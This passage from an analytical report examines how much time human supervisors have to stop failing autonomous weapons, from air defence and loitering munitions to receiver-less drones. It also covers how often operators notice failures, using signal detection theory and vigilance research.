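# Human intervention time and failure detection in autonomous weapon systems

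## Autonomous weapons and the people who supervise them

An autonomous weapon system can choose and attack a target without a further decision by a person. Armed forces have used such weapons for decades, mostly to shoot down missiles that arrive too fast for a crew to handle one by one. Most of these systems have an operator who watches them and can stop them. Much of the trust in these weapons depends on the expectation that, if one targets a friendly aircraft or a civilian vehicle, the operator will notice and step in before anyone dies. Whether that trust is justified depends on how much time the weapon leaves for a person to intervene, how much time the person needs, and how often people notice such failures at all.

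There is no internationally agreed definition of an autonomous weapon system. The U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), the directive that sets American policy, gives a much-quoted one: a system that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator", where "engage" means attack. This definition depends on the operator's role in targeting rather than the machine's sophistication, so it can include a naval gun from the 1980s and exclude a drone with modern AI for which a soldier picks every target.

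Boulanin, Davison and colleagues (2020) point out in *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* that whoever activates an autonomous weapon does not know which target it will strike, or when, or where, because the surroundings trigger the attack. They describe three kinds of control. An operator can supervise the weapon, and commanders can limit the weapon itself (its target types, area and running time) or the environment, for instance by using it only where there are no civilians.

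### In, on and out of the loop

People who write about autonomous weapons usually sort them by the person's place in the "loop" of detecting, deciding and firing. With a human *in the loop*, the weapon may find and track a target, but it does not fire until an operator approves. With a human *on the loop*, the weapon fires by itself while an operator watches and can stop it. With the human *out of the loop*, the weapon acts by itself and nobody can stop it, either because its designers provided no way to do so or because the radio link has been lost.

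The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), a briefing paper for members of the US Congress, matches "in the loop" to the directive's category "semi-autonomous", "on the loop" to "operator-supervised", and "out of the loop" to "autonomous". The match is useful but inexact, because the primer contrasts supervised weapons with autonomous ones, whereas the directive counts supervised weapons as autonomous, since they too select and attack targets without further input. A weapon that the directive calls autonomous may therefore still have an operator who can stop it.

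A person "in the loop" may still be unable to stop the weapon. The directive's semi-autonomous class includes "fire and forget" missiles, which home in by themselves on a target that a person has selected. That person was in the loop for the selection but may have no way to call the missile back after launch.

The U.S. Department of Defense directive defines an operator-supervised weapon system as one designed to let operators intervene and end an engagement, including when the weapon fails, "before unacceptable levels of damage occur". This is possible only if the operator can see the failure, understand it and act while there is still time to prevent that damage. The definition doesn't specify how many seconds the operator must have or how likely the operator must be to notice the failure. It describes what the system "is designed to" allow and doesn't address whether operators have managed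 to intervene in time.

"Failure" here also includes more than breakdown. The directive's list of causes includes software errors, malfunctions, jamming, decoys, human error and unforeseen battlefield situations. The most important result is an unintended engagement, which can happen even when every component works. An unintended engagement is the use of force against people or objects that the commander or operator did not mean to attack.

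### The weapons

Air defence systems are the classic supervised weapons. At least 89 countries had automatic ones by 2017, according to *Mapping the Development of Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2017), a survey by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI). Three American systems matter most for what follows. Aegis links a warship's radars, computers and missiles. Patriot is a land-based missile system that shoots down aircraft and missiles. Phalanx is a radar-guided, rapid-fire gun that serves as a ship's last defence against incoming missiles.

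Such air defence systems have two modes of fire. In one, the operator must approve every launch. In the other, the system fires at whatever meets its preset criteria while the operator supervises and can abort. Which mode a Patriot crew uses depends on the threat and the circumstances. Aegis crews reserve the fully automatic mode for self-defence against anti-ship cruise missiles. SIPRI assumes that guns like Phalanx normally run in the supervised mode, though it found too little public information to compare different forces' rules. In *Written Evidence (AIW0014)* to the UK Parliament, Watts reports that Phalanx can track six targets at once and, in automatic mode, can detect, track and engage missiles without immediate human supervision.

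Phalanx also shows that a weapon can select targets using very little information. Its control system checks whether an object is approaching, whether its predicted path will hit the ship, and whether its speed is within set limits, but these checks don't establish whose object it is. Larger systems often carry equipment that sends a radio query to an approaching aircraft and listens for a friendly reply, but SIPRI notes that such equipment is uncommon on close-in guns. Forces compensate by loading the flight paths of civilian and friendly aircraft into their air defence systems and marking out zones where it is safe to shoot. If that information is wrong, the gun can treat a friendly aircraft as a valid target when its course and speed meet the criteria, and it will not report a fault.

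Active protection systems do a similar job for tanks and other armoured vehicles. Sensors detect an incoming rocket or missile, and the system fires a small charge or projectile to destroy it close to the vehicle. One system with a reaction time of 300 milliseconds could stop a typical anti-tank missile only if the missile came from at least 400 metres away. A German system reacts in under one millisecond. SIPRI concludes that this is too little time for a person to authorise or even supervise a single engagement. The crew can still override the system or shut it down, but in practice this only prevents later wrong shots, so the term "supervised" overstates the crew's control.

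Loitering munitions are drones with a built-in warhead. They circle over an area until they or their operator find a target, then dive into it. The Israeli Harpy has hunted radar transmitters in this way since the early 1990s. A July 2026 Just Security article, *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, says the Harpy arguably met the American definition of an autonomous weapon even then. *Automation and Autonomy in Loitering Munitions Catalogue* (Watts and Bode, 2023) documents the automation in 24 models.

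The newest group consists of drones that recognise targets with onboard software. *Defining Autonomy*, a 2026 paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, describes this as routine in Ukraine and puts drones' share of strike missions at roughly 80 percent on both sides. It is less clear how much any of these drones can do without a person. Just Security relays reports that the Russian V2U can perceive, select and attack targets without an operator. CSIS holds that nobody has yet fielded true end-to-end autonomy and that the V2U comes closest. The two accounts conflict less than they seem to, because CSIS requires a drone to take a goal, plan its own route, navigate without GPS, find the target and decide how to strike it, while the American definition requires only selection and attack.

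### What an operator does to intervene

"Stopping" a weapon can mean several different actions. The mildest is to withhold fire, which blocks the weapon from shooting while its sensors keep tracking. This works only before the first round leaves the barrel or launcher. An operator can also switch the weapon from automatic fire to a mode that requires approval for each launch. This protects anything the weapon has not yet attacked but does not affect a missile already in the air.

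Aborting a munition in flight requires a working radio link and a munition designed to accept an abort command. Operators cannot recall a shell fired from a gun, but they can often call off a loitering munition until a certain point in the attack. In earlier versions of the American Switchblade 600, according to Just Security, operators did most of the flying and gave up control only at the final dive, so they could not abort after the dive began. The same munition could keep pursuing a selected target after losing its radio link, when the operator could no longer abort the attack.

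The bluntest way to intervene is to cut the power. A tank crew can shut down the tank's active protection system by hand, but the tank then loses that protection. Every intervention with a defensive weapon reduces protection to some degree. An operator who stops a working system by mistake may let a real missile through, and so may have good reason to hesitate before pressing a stop button. The U.S. Department of Defense acknowledges this trade-off in its definition of failure, under which minimising risk means reducing unintended engagements to an acceptable level rather than never firing.

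### Approving is not the same as intervening

Discussions of human control often conflate two tasks an operator may have. One is to approve a recommendation, where the system presents a target and nothing happens until the operator has judged it and agreed. The other is to intervene in a failure, where the system is already acting, or about to act, and will continue unless the operator stops it.

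In the approval task, the weapon fires only if the operator approves, so a slow decision may leave the ship undefended. In the intervention task, the weapon fires unless the operator stops it, and people it should never have fired at may die if the operator is slow.

When operators are asked to approve a target, the prompt tells them that there is a decision to make and roughly what it is. A failure may come with no prompt, so the operator has to pick it out of the system's ordinary behaviour and recognise it as a failure before deciding what to do and acting. The time operators take to approve targets is therefore a poor guide to how fast they would stop a weapon that has gone wrong, because it leaves out noticing the failure, which may take longest and may never happen.

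Errors can also come from the people supervising the weapon. When the crew of the USS *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655 in 1988, the ship's Aegis system had reported the aircraft correctly, but the crew misread the report and chose to fire. More time to stop the system would not have helped, because it had not malfunctioned.

An operator's task can depend more on settings and orders than on hardware. The American company Anduril has marketed its Altius drones as having an operator "on the loop", able to step in if something goes wrong. In a 2023 interview cited by Just Security, its chief executive said that the operator still makes the final call to engage or abort, which means the operator's task is to approve attacks. Under another policy, the same unmodified drone would need a supervisor to catch its mistakes.

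### Why the question matters in 2026

The Pentagon has begun to envisage that change of policy. In April 2026 it revised its doctrine on joint targeting, the procedures by which US forces decide what to fire at. The document is not public, but Bloomberg reporters reviewed it, and NDTV carried their report in June. The doctrine describes current systems as ones in which a human initiates actions. A new chapter on the future envisions "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". This would move the person from in the loop to on the loop, where the job is to intervene rather than approve. The chapter also says that the speed of future warfare may require completely autonomous systems.

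This forecast is part of a doctrine and does not change any weapon's operating mode. The doctrine also warns against over-reliance on AI output without human oversight and calls for clear ethical guidelines, but does not supply them. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions and that the department's AI does not autonomously select or strike targets. The second claim can be true only if "AI" excludes older automatic weapons such as Phalanx, which autonomously selects and strikes targets. In June, the White House ordered a revision of the directive on autonomous weapons, and that revision is pending.

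In a memo of 30 November 2026, the officials in charge of a planned US Autonomous Warfare Command set October 2027 as the date for its initial capability (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). The command is meant to bring the military's scattered drone efforts under one headquarters and build large numbers of unmanned systems cheaply.

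The more drones a military uses, the harder it is to have a person approve each shot. CSIS reports that a typical Ukrainian or Russian strike takes three to six people for a single small attack drone, and it sees software as the only way to reduce that number. Anduril advertises teams of drones under one operator. Militaries also want drones that can carry on alone, because jamming makes a drone useless if it depends on its radio link. But such a drone is most autonomous when its supervisor can no longer reach it.

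### How researchers study supervisors

Most of what is known about people in this position comes from human factors research, which studies how people perform when they work with machines and how a machine's design helps or hinders them. Its main tool is the simulator study. Researchers seat volunteers in a mock-up of a cockpit, car or control station, let the automation run normally for a while, and then make it fail. They record whether each person notices, how long the first response takes, and often where the person was looking. Because the researchers choose when the failure happens, they can time reactions to a fraction of a second, and they can put dozens of people through the same emergency without hurting anyone. Simulators don't fully reproduce real conditions, however. The volunteers know that nobody will die, they tend to suspect that something is going to happen, and a session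 may last only an hour, while a real watch lasts many.

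## The time available and the time a person needs

A supervisor can prevent harm only by finishing before it happens, so part of the question about human supervision is plain arithmetic. The time available runs from the first sign of a failure to the last moment at which stopping the weapon still prevents the harm. The time needed starts at the same first sign and ends when the operator's action takes effect on the weapon. It is a sum of five parts:

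time needed = noticing + understanding + deciding + acting + system delay

Supervision works if this sum is no larger than the time available. One slow part can make the sum too large. For example, an operator with excellent reflexes still fails if the radio command reaches the missile after it has hit.

Whether a person has enough time to intervene also depends on which harm they are trying to prevent. If a gun opens fire on a friendly aircraft, the operator may lose the chance to save that aircraft with the first burst but still have minutes to save the next one. Scharre (2016), in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, a report for the Center for a New American Security, concedes that an operator may learn of a failure only after it has done damage. The operator can then only limit the harm. Claims that a person "can intervene" often leave unclear whether that person can save the first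 victim or only later ones.

### Where the seconds go

If an alarm signals the weapon's failure, the operator may notice in a second or so. If the weapon fails silently, the operator has to spot the fault in its behaviour, which can take minutes or never happen, partly because people check a machine less when it has been working well.

People can take far longer to understand a failure than to notice it. At the Three Mile Island nuclear power plant in 1979, as Scharre recounts, the operators reacted quickly to the first problem. But they took eight minutes to discover that a valve in the emergency cooling system was closed, and two hours and 20 minutes to discover that a different valve was stuck open. A repair tag hid the indicator light for the closed valve, and the light for the open one had failed. The astronauts on the Apollo 13 spacecraft noticed a failure at once because they heard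 a bang and felt a jolt, but they and ground control needed 17 minutes to trace its source.

Bad information makes this worse. Williams and Yampolskiy (2021) argue in *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* that an AI that reports only a malfunction is easier to fix than one that gives misleading information.

The supervisor of a gun only needs to recognize that it should stop, whereas the operators at Three Mile Island had to find the right remedy, because a reactor core stays hot after shutdown. But stopping a gun that is working properly leaves the ship exposed, so the supervisor will want to be fairly sure before stopping it, which takes time.

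Scharre relays an episode that suggests how long a decision takes in good conditions. During the Kosovo air campaign of April 1999, the crew of an American F-15E launched an AGM-130, a guided weapon that an officer in the aircraft steers by watching a picture from its nose. The target was a suspected Serbian radar. Twelve seconds before impact, the picture became clearer and the crew saw what looked like a church steeple. About nine seconds later, with three seconds left, the officer announced that he was ditching the weapon in a field, and steered it there. He was trained, had a live picture, was already steering and had only one weapon to watch. This is a single anecdote, and the weapon had not malfunctioned, but a supervisor facing a silent failure with several weapons to watch would probably be no quicker.

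Acting is usually the shortest part, provided the operator has the control within reach and the authority to use it. Acting takes longer if the operator must first find the right menu or ask a superior.

The system then adds its own delay. On a ship or in a vehicle, the command travels by wire, and Scharre points out that the crew can also physically disable the weapon if the software fails. A remote supervisor has neither advantage. If the link runs through a satellite in geostationary orbit, about 36,000 km up, the picture takes roughly a quarter of a second to reach the operator and the command takes as long to go back, not counting processing time. A drone flying at 50 metres a second covers about 24 metres in that time.

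Lipton (2023) notes in *From Land Mines to Drones, Tech Has Driven Fears About Autonomous Arms* that crews generally cannot recall homing munitions after firing them, and quotes Scharre's comparison with an attack dog that police send after a suspect. The time available to intervene therefore ends at launch, however long the flight. The American HARM, a missile that homes in on radars, flies for about four and a half minutes. A crew that realised its mistake ten seconds after launch could not call it back for the rest of the flight.

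A link can also fail during a mission, so designers must decide beforehand what the weapon will do if that happens. Scharre distinguishes three policies. Under "fail-safe", the vehicle attacks only targets that a person has already authorised. Under "fail-dangerous", it may also use limited lethal force to defend itself. Under "fail-deadly", it may attack new targets without approval, which means that a supervised weapon becomes unsupervised if the enemy jams the radio.

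### How much harm a delay does

Five seconds of delay matter little with some weapons and a great deal with others. Scharre's explanation is that a failing weapon's "damage potential" depends on how dangerous its task is and how long it runs before somebody corrects it. The speed of its attacks, its ammunition and its reach matter too. As a rough formula, which he gives only in words:

harm = harm per attack × attacks per second × seconds until someone stops it

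If no one stops it, a malfunctioning autonomous weapon can keep firing until its ammunition runs out. Scharre compares this to a runaway gun, a defective machine gun that keeps firing after the soldier releases the trigger, until the ammunition runs out or someone breaks the ammunition link that feeds it (Common Dreams, 2021). Unlike a runaway gun, an autonomous weapon with a targeting fault also aims its own fire.

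A hypothetical gun that fires 18 rounds a second would fire 90 in the five seconds a supervisor might need to stop it. If it carries only 60, it is empty after 3.3 seconds, before the supervisor can intervene. Ten such guns with at least 90 rounds each can fire 900 in those five seconds if they run the same faulty software and meet the same conditions. Scharre particularly emphasizes this multiplication because a flaw in one weapon is likely to be present in every copy.

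He also compares how much damage the same fault could do in four weapons. All four could carry the same radar-seeking sensor and targeting program, and in each case the program mistakes friendly radars for enemy ones. A HARM can hit only one friendly radar, and only if it is close to one during its short flight. The Harpy loitering munition can also hit only one, but it is more likely to find one because it searches a wide area for more than two and a half hours. A hypothetical drone that needs a person to approve each target might fire a missile at a friendly radar after a mistaken approval, but the person could then refuse the remaining targets. A drone that needs no approval could keep attacking friendly radars until it ran out of missiles, and might stay in the air for 8 to 24 hours.

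Weapons that need human approval for every shot also kill the wrong people. In March 2003, during the Iraq war, the crew of an American Patriot battery approved a shot at a British Tornado jet that the system had misidentified as an enemy missile. Both men in the aircraft died. Scharre discusses this case and argues that approval still separates each shot from the next, as a circuit breaker on a stock exchange halts trading before one fall causes another. He also argues that thousands of people are very unlikely to make exactly the same mistake in the same way, whereas thousands of copies of a program may.

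Scharre's argument is only partly convincing. Approval limits the damage if the operator learns that one shot was wrong before approving the next, but the Patriot could not report that it had hit a friendly aircraft. A day after the Tornado's loss, a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16, whose pilot fired on the radar and destroyed it. Differences between operators also protect less than they seem to when every crew has learned to trust the same display, and an Army investigation criticised the Patriot community for "trusting the system without question". The argument supports the narrower claim that approval caps the harm from each mistake, but it gives little reason to think that approval makes the first mistake less likely.

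### Why an average response time misleads

People take different amounts of time to do the same task, and the same person's time varies from day to day. A supervisor whose average response time is short enough may still respond too late quite often.

In another example with invented numbers, operators who notice a failure take a median of three seconds in total to stop the weapon. Their times follow a lognormal distribution, a common choice for response times because it cannot go below zero and has a long tail of slow responses. With a log standard deviation of 0.5, about two thirds of the responses fall between 1.8 and 4.9 seconds, and the mean is 3 × e^(0.5²/2), or 3.4 seconds.

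If the time available is five seconds, 15% of responses take too long, even though the mean response time is 3.4 seconds. The slowest 5% take longer than 6.8 seconds.

So far the calculation covers only failures that operators notice. If they notice 70% of all failures and stop 85% of those in time, they stop about 59% of all failures in time (0.70 × 0.85). The table shows how this result changes with the time available and the share of failures that operators notice.

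| Time available | 70% noticed | 90% noticed | All noticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 seconds | 35% stopped | 45% stopped | 50% stopped |
| 5 seconds | 59% stopped | 76% stopped | 85% stopped |
| 10 seconds | 69% stopped | 89% stopped | 99% stopped |

Doubling the available time from five seconds to ten raises the share of failures stopped in time from 59% to 69%. More time than that adds almost nothing, because the remaining failures go unnoticed. Raising the share of failures noticed to 90% adds 17 points even if the available time stays at five seconds. For a weapon with these numbers, a designer who worked only on speed would be addressing the smaller problem, though speed would be the larger one if only three seconds were available.

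The mean delay is useful when a gun does harm steadily until someone stops it. Multiplied by the rate of fire, it gives the average number of rounds fired per failure that the operator notices, here 18 × 3.4, or about 61, assuming the gun has enough ammunition. The mean is of little use when there is a deadline.

The calculation assumes that whether a person notices a failure is unrelated to how fast they respond. But a failure that is hard to notice is probably also slow to understand, so the true share could be lower. These percentages should not be used to judge any weapon.

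### How much time different weapons leave

Active protection systems on armoured vehicles leave the least time for a person to intervene. SIPRI's examples react in 300 milliseconds or less, and a person needs about 200 milliseconds just to press a button when a light flashes, even when they are expecting it.

Systems that protect bases from rockets and mortar rounds have more time. Ignoring air resistance, a mortar round fired at 45 degrees that lands 4 km away spends about 29 seconds in the air. The American C-RAM (counter-rocket, artillery and mortar) system fits a human decision into an interval of this kind. According to an operator quoted by Scharre, the crew checks that the target is a rocket or mortar round and that no friendly aircraft is in the way, then presses a button to authorise the shot. The machine tracks the target, aims, and marks out a no-fire sector around each friendly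 aircraft, which leaves the person a task small enough to do in seconds. However, *Autonomous Weapons Systems Safety* (Hall, 2017) counts C-RAM among the defences that use force autonomously. Hall was an autonomy analyst on the US Joint Staff, so this classification is a reason to doubt that every C-RAM shot requires a person to press the button.

The curvature of the earth limits how much warning a ship gets of a low-flying missile. A radar cannot detect a missile below its horizon, and the usual approximation for the maximum detection distance in kilometres is 4.12 × (√antenna height + √missile height), with the heights in metres. An antenna 20 metres above the water can first detect a missile flying at five metres when it is about 28 km away. At 300 metres a second the missile arrives in about 92 seconds, and at 900 metres a second in about 31.

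The crew can't use all of that time, because the interceptor needs some of it to reach the missile. Assume that the interceptor averages 1,000 metres a second and must hit the missile 10 km from the ship. The slower missile reaches that point after 59 seconds and the interceptor takes ten seconds to get there, so the crew must launch within 49 seconds. For the faster missile, the same calculation leaves the crew about ten seconds. The radar also has to confirm the track in that time, and a crew that wants the chance of a second shot has to fire the first one sooner.

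Those are the times for deciding to shoot at a real missile. The time for stopping a wrong shot is different, because a ship's system in automatic mode may fire as soon as a track meets its criteria rather than wait for the last possible moment. If the track is a friendly aircraft 25 km away, the crew may have only a few seconds after first detection to withhold fire. If the aircraft is approaching at 250 metres a second, the interceptor would meet it 20 seconds after launch. The crew can use those 20 seconds to stop the shot only if the interceptor accepts an abort command.

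A loitering munition can stay in the air for hours, but its supervisor may have only seconds to intervene. If the first sign that it has picked the wrong target is its dive, the supervisor has only until the dive ends. A dive from 1,000 metres at 100 metres a second takes ten seconds. Scharre doubts that operators can recall the Harpy at all.

A person supervising a swarm must also divide their attention among the drones. If one person watches ten drones in turn for three seconds each, a drone that goes wrong just after the supervisor looks away will go unwatched for 27 seconds. Approving targets poses a similar problem. An opinion article in The Cipher Brief reports that Ukraine's Avengers software can identify up to 12,000 enemy assets a week, or about one every 50 seconds, day and night. Many analysts share that work, but the article warns that they could end up approving what they can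 no longer check.

The same article argues for letting some weapons fire without approval. Ukraine's Octopus interceptor drone is designed to destroy incoming drones without a person approving each intercept. In a mass attack, the article argues, waiting for approval can lead to more deaths than letting the interceptor fire "within fractions of a second" under rules set beforehand. The argument is serious when the targets are unmanned and the sky is otherwise empty, but it weakens when friendly pilots are flying. Not all of Ukraine's interceptors are this automated. Outlook India reports that, according to the defence ministry, operators of a new generation of interceptors still pick the target and order the attack.

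If both sides automate their weapons, combat may speed up further. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Scharre pointed to stock trading, where people cannot intervene in milliseconds, and wondered whether opposing weapons could escalate a fight as trading programs have caused sudden crashes. Exchanges can halt trading during a crash, but no one can do the same in a war.

| Weapon | Time scale | Basis | What a supervisor can still stop |
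|---|---|---|---|
| Active protection system | Under 1 to 300 milliseconds to react | SIPRI | Later shots only |
| Rocket and mortar defence | About 29 seconds of flight for a mortar round | Calculation above | A wrong shot, if the system waits for approval |
| Ship defence | 10 to 49 seconds to launch an interceptor | Calculation above | A wrong shot before launch, and sometimes after it |
| HARM anti-radar missile | About 4.5 minutes of flight | Scharre | Generally nothing after launch |
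| Harpy loitering munition | More than 2.5 hours in the air | Scharre | Possibly nothing after launch |
| Octopus interceptor drone | Fractions of a second to fire | The Cipher Brief | Later intercepts, if a link exists |

The weapons that stay in the air longest do not give a supervisor the most time to intervene. A C-RAM operator can stop a wrong shot by pressing a button within a few seconds, while a Harpy crew may be unable to stop one even in two hours.

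### Weapons that leave no time at all

Some drones carry no equipment for receiving a command. On 6 July 2026 a Russian drone attack on a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia killed a 19-year-old student and two men. Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of a New York Times investigation, reports that the drones had cameras but no antennas for contact with an operator. The drone that killed the three people flew in a group of about six, none of which was transmitting. Ukrainian investigators believe that operators programmed it to fly to the petrol station and left its onboard computer to pick the exact target, probably propane tanks.

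The drone seems to have failed even at that. According to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone*, it did not get round a building near the station and exploded there. Nobody could steer it round the building or break off the attack, as a pilot with a video link might have done.

The account comes from Ukrainian officials and experts, and Russia has not confirmed it. The New York Times reporters saw the wreckage of two similar drones, but their article does not show the wreckage of the drone that killed the three. Rzeczpospolita's *Rosja testuje nową broń AI. Są pierwsze ofiary* points out that a missing antenna does not prove that a drone chooses its own targets, because the drone could be following a programmed route. The evidence for target selection is the code and the stored images that Ukrainian experts say they found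 on the computer. This dispute matters little for supervision, because if the drone had no receiver, no one could have stopped it after launch, whether it was choosing a target or flying to fixed coordinates.

The Russian V2U drone seems to be built the same way. CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* reports that Ukrainian analysts found intercepted examples lacked the parts an operator would need to control them. The drones appear to coordinate in groups using visual markings, so they can act together without radio traffic, and a supervisor has no channel to intervene.

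Ukraine reportedly went further, and did so earlier. In June 2026, New Scientist's *Fully autonomous drones have killed human soldiers for the first time* reported a test from about two years before. According to HuffPost Greece's *Εξολοθρευτές στο μέτωπο*, ten quadcopters flew three to five kilometres towards the front in about ten minutes, then switched to a "Terminator mode" in which an AI model searched for targets and attacked them. The unit that launched them had no link to them and no video feed. It later sent piloted drones to inspect the area, and concluded from what they found that the ten quadcopters had killed a couple of soldiers and destroyed a truck.

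All of this comes from Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a drone manufacturer who supplied the technology and was not in charge of the test. No recording shows the attacks. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) notes that Kyiv has not confirmed the test and officially prohibits the use of AI in the final stage of an interception. It also says that the drones cut their communications link. If the link worked until then, the unit had up to ten minutes to call them back. After that it could not, and it would have learned of any attack on a civilian car only from the piloted drones, if at all.

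Both cases have a possible precedent in Libya. Newshub's *Drones that kill without human input already used in conflicts* (2021) quotes a UN panel's description of drones there that "were programmed to attack targets without requiring data connectivity" to an operator. The panel's report did not make clear whether the drones had killed anyone.

Scharre divides control over an autonomous system into the ability to predict what it will do in a given place and the ability to correct it when it does something else. No one can correct a drone without a receiver after launch, so whoever launches it has to judge in advance what it will find and how it will react. The only later decision is whether to launch another. The drones at Zaporizhzhia came in waves, so someone could have made that decision between waves, but the drones sent back no pictures of what the last wave had hit.

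## How supervisors notice, or miss, a failure

A supervisor with a working link and enough time to intervene still has to notice that the weapon is doing something wrong. Some failures set off an alarm, while others leave the display looking normal, so the chance of noticing depends first on the kind of failure.

### Kinds of failure, from obvious to hidden

The easiest failure to notice is an announced failure, a loss of function that comes with an alarm. When a radar stops working and a light flashes, the operator knows at once that there is a problem, even if finding the cause takes much longer. An announced failure seldom leads to an unintended engagement, because a weapon that cannot detect anything usually does not shoot, but it may leave a ship unprotected.

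A runaway action is almost as obvious, because anyone nearby can hear a gun that keeps firing after its target is gone, though the harm may have begun by then.

Gradual degradation is harder to spot because no moment looks very different from the one before. In *Ironies of Automation*, an influential paper on industrial plants, Bainbridge (1983) points out that a good automatic controller can compensate for a growing fault, which "camouflages" the fault until it is too large to correct. Bainbridge therefore wants automatic systems to "fail obviously".

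Engineers today often want nearly the opposite. *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy* (Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn, 2025) proposes a checklist for AI that works with people. One of its questions is whether performance degrades gracefully near the edge of the conditions the system was designed for. Graceful degradation keeps a weapon useful for longer in bad weather, but it gives the supervisor no clear moment to step in. The system could warn the supervisor when it nears that edge, though Larwood and colleagues concede that the edge can be hard to detect.

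A weapon can also do what its designers intended and still attack something the commander wanted to spare. An anti-radar munition might correctly identify an enemy radar that stands next to a hospital. The display is accurate in this case, so the supervisor can notice the problem, but only if they know what the commander wanted and that the hospital is there.

Confident misidentification is the hardest failure to notice. When an air defence system misidentifies a friendly jet as an enemy missile, its display shows the same symbol and the same kind of data as for a real missile. Reading the display more carefully doesn't help, because the error arose before the information reached the screen. To catch it, the operator needs evidence from another source, such as a radio call, a flight schedule or a second sensor, and time to compare that evidence with the display.

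An operator can see that something is wrong when an AI system's recommendation keeps changing, a problem Larwood and colleagues call instability. The operator has no such sign when the system makes the same mistake consistently and does not report how uncertain it is. According to Larwood and colleagues, AI systems routinely lack techniques for handling and reporting uncertainty.

### Sensitivity and threshold

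*Signal detection theory* separates two causes of a missed signal. The person may not have perceived it, or may have perceived something and decided that it wasn't worth reporting.

Suppose that every engagement looks wrong to the supervisor to some degree. Faulty engagements look worse on average than sound ones, but both vary, so a sound engagement of an oddly moving missile may look worse than a faulty engagement of a friendly jet. The supervisor intervenes whenever an engagement looks worse than some threshold. Stopping a faulty engagement is a *hit*, letting one through is a *miss*, and stopping a sound one is a *false alarm*.

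*Sensitivity* is the distance between the average faulty engagement and the average sound one on this scale, in standard deviations. If the impressions from both kinds follow bell curves of the same width, two rates are enough to calculate it:

sensitivity = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

Here z converts a percentage into a position on the bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0, 95% becomes 1.64 and 5% becomes −1.64. A supervisor who stops 95% of faulty engagements and 5% of sound ones has a sensitivity of about 3.3, which would be excellent. Sensitivity ranged from 1 to 3 in a set of 1963 experiments described in *The vigilance decrement* (2025), a review by psychologists at Dalhousie University in Canada.

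A clearer display can raise sensitivity. Moving the threshold cannot, because it only trades misses for false alarms.

### Why most alarms are false

If one in 1,000 of a weapon's engagements is faulty (an invented figure), then 100,000 engagements include 100 faulty ones and 99,900 sound ones. A monitor, human or automatic, that flags 95% of the faulty engagements and 5% of the sound ones raises 95 correct flags and 4,995 false ones. Only about 2% of its flags point to a real fault, even though it correctly classifies 95% of both faulty and sound engagements.

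A higher threshold removes most of the false flags, at a price. The table keeps sensitivity at 3.3 and changes only the threshold.

| Threshold | Faulty engagements flagged, of 100 | Sound engagements flagged, of 99,900 | Share of flags that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 95 | 4,995 | 2% |
| Medium | 83 | 999 | 8% |
| High | 58 | 100 | 37% |

Parasuraman and Riley's *Humans and Automation* (1997) names false alarms as a common reason people neglect automated systems, and says that designers often set the alarm threshold without considering how rare the condition is. A crew that has checked 50 alarms and found one real fault has good reason to take the next alarm less seriously.

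The theory also gives a best threshold. The supervisor should intervene when the evidence is at least R times as likely to come from a faulty engagement as from a sound one, where

R = (sound engagements ÷ faulty engagements) × (cost of a false alarm ÷ cost of a miss)

If a miss and a false alarm are equally bad, R is 999, and the best possible supervisor in this example catches only about 32 of the 100 faulty engagements. If a miss is 100 times as bad as a false alarm, R is about 10, and the best threshold is close to the medium one in the table. A skilled and diligent supervisor can therefore miss most failures by treating needless stops as a serious mistake, which they often are for a defensive weapon. If commanders don't tell their crews how to weigh the two mistakes, each operator has to set the threshold alone.

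### Attention fades within half an hour

During the Second World War, British airmen on long patrols over the Bay of Biscay watched radar screens for blips that indicated German submarines. They were well trained and highly motivated, but they missed more blips as a patrol went on. *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a chapter in the National Academies book *Workload Transition*, recounts how the Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to study the problem. Mackworth had people watch a clock-like dial whose pointer moved in single steps, and report the occasional double step. Their accuracy fell by about 10% in the first half hour, then more slowly for the rest of the two-hour session.

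Many later experiments also found this vigilance decrement. The decline is usually complete after 20 to 35 minutes, and at least half of it occurs in the first 15.

Bainbridge concludes from such studies that even a highly motivated person cannot maintain effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happens, and that monitoring for unlikely faults is therefore "humanly impossible". *The vigilance decrement* reproduces results from three early laboratories that show a more moderate decline. In one, the share of signals detected fell from about 85% to 75%. In the other two, it fell from around 70% to slightly above 50%, over 80 minutes in one and two hours in the other.

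But those signals came about 30 times an hour, and a weapon supervisor may wait months for a failure. Detection gets worse as signals become rarer. It also gets worse when people do not know when or where a signal will appear, and when they must pick it out of a fast stream of ordinary events, as on a busy air defence screen. However, laboratory signals are often brief and faint, whereas a wrong track may stay on the screen for many seconds. This difference helps the supervisor, as *Vigilance and Target Detection* reports that people detect longer signals more often, up to about four seconds.

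Researchers have disagreed since 1963 about what declines. That year, the psychologists Broadbent and Gregory attributed the change to a higher threshold, while another pair found falling sensitivity. A third possibility is that people stop attending for stretches because they daydream or look away. In 2016 Thomson and colleagues asked people to respond to words for four-legged animals and included a few words for animals without four legs. When the researchers compared only the animal words, they found that the threshold had risen over time and sensitivity had not fallen. Critics objected that they had ignored much of the older evidence. A newer method at first showed all three changes, but when other researchers applied it to a large set of data, they found lapses of attention instead of a loss of sensitivity. The Dalhousie review says several causes probably operate at once.

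The dispute affects how a supervisor's job should be designed. If operators raise their threshold because they have learned that failures are rare, clear instructions about the consequences of a miss might lower it again. If they have stopped looking, instructions will do little, and they need breaks or a signal that draws their eyes back. Mackworth's own results suggest the second approach. A half-hour break, a telephone call, or telling people how well they were doing reduced or removed the decline, but urging them to pay special attention had no effect.

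### Rare targets

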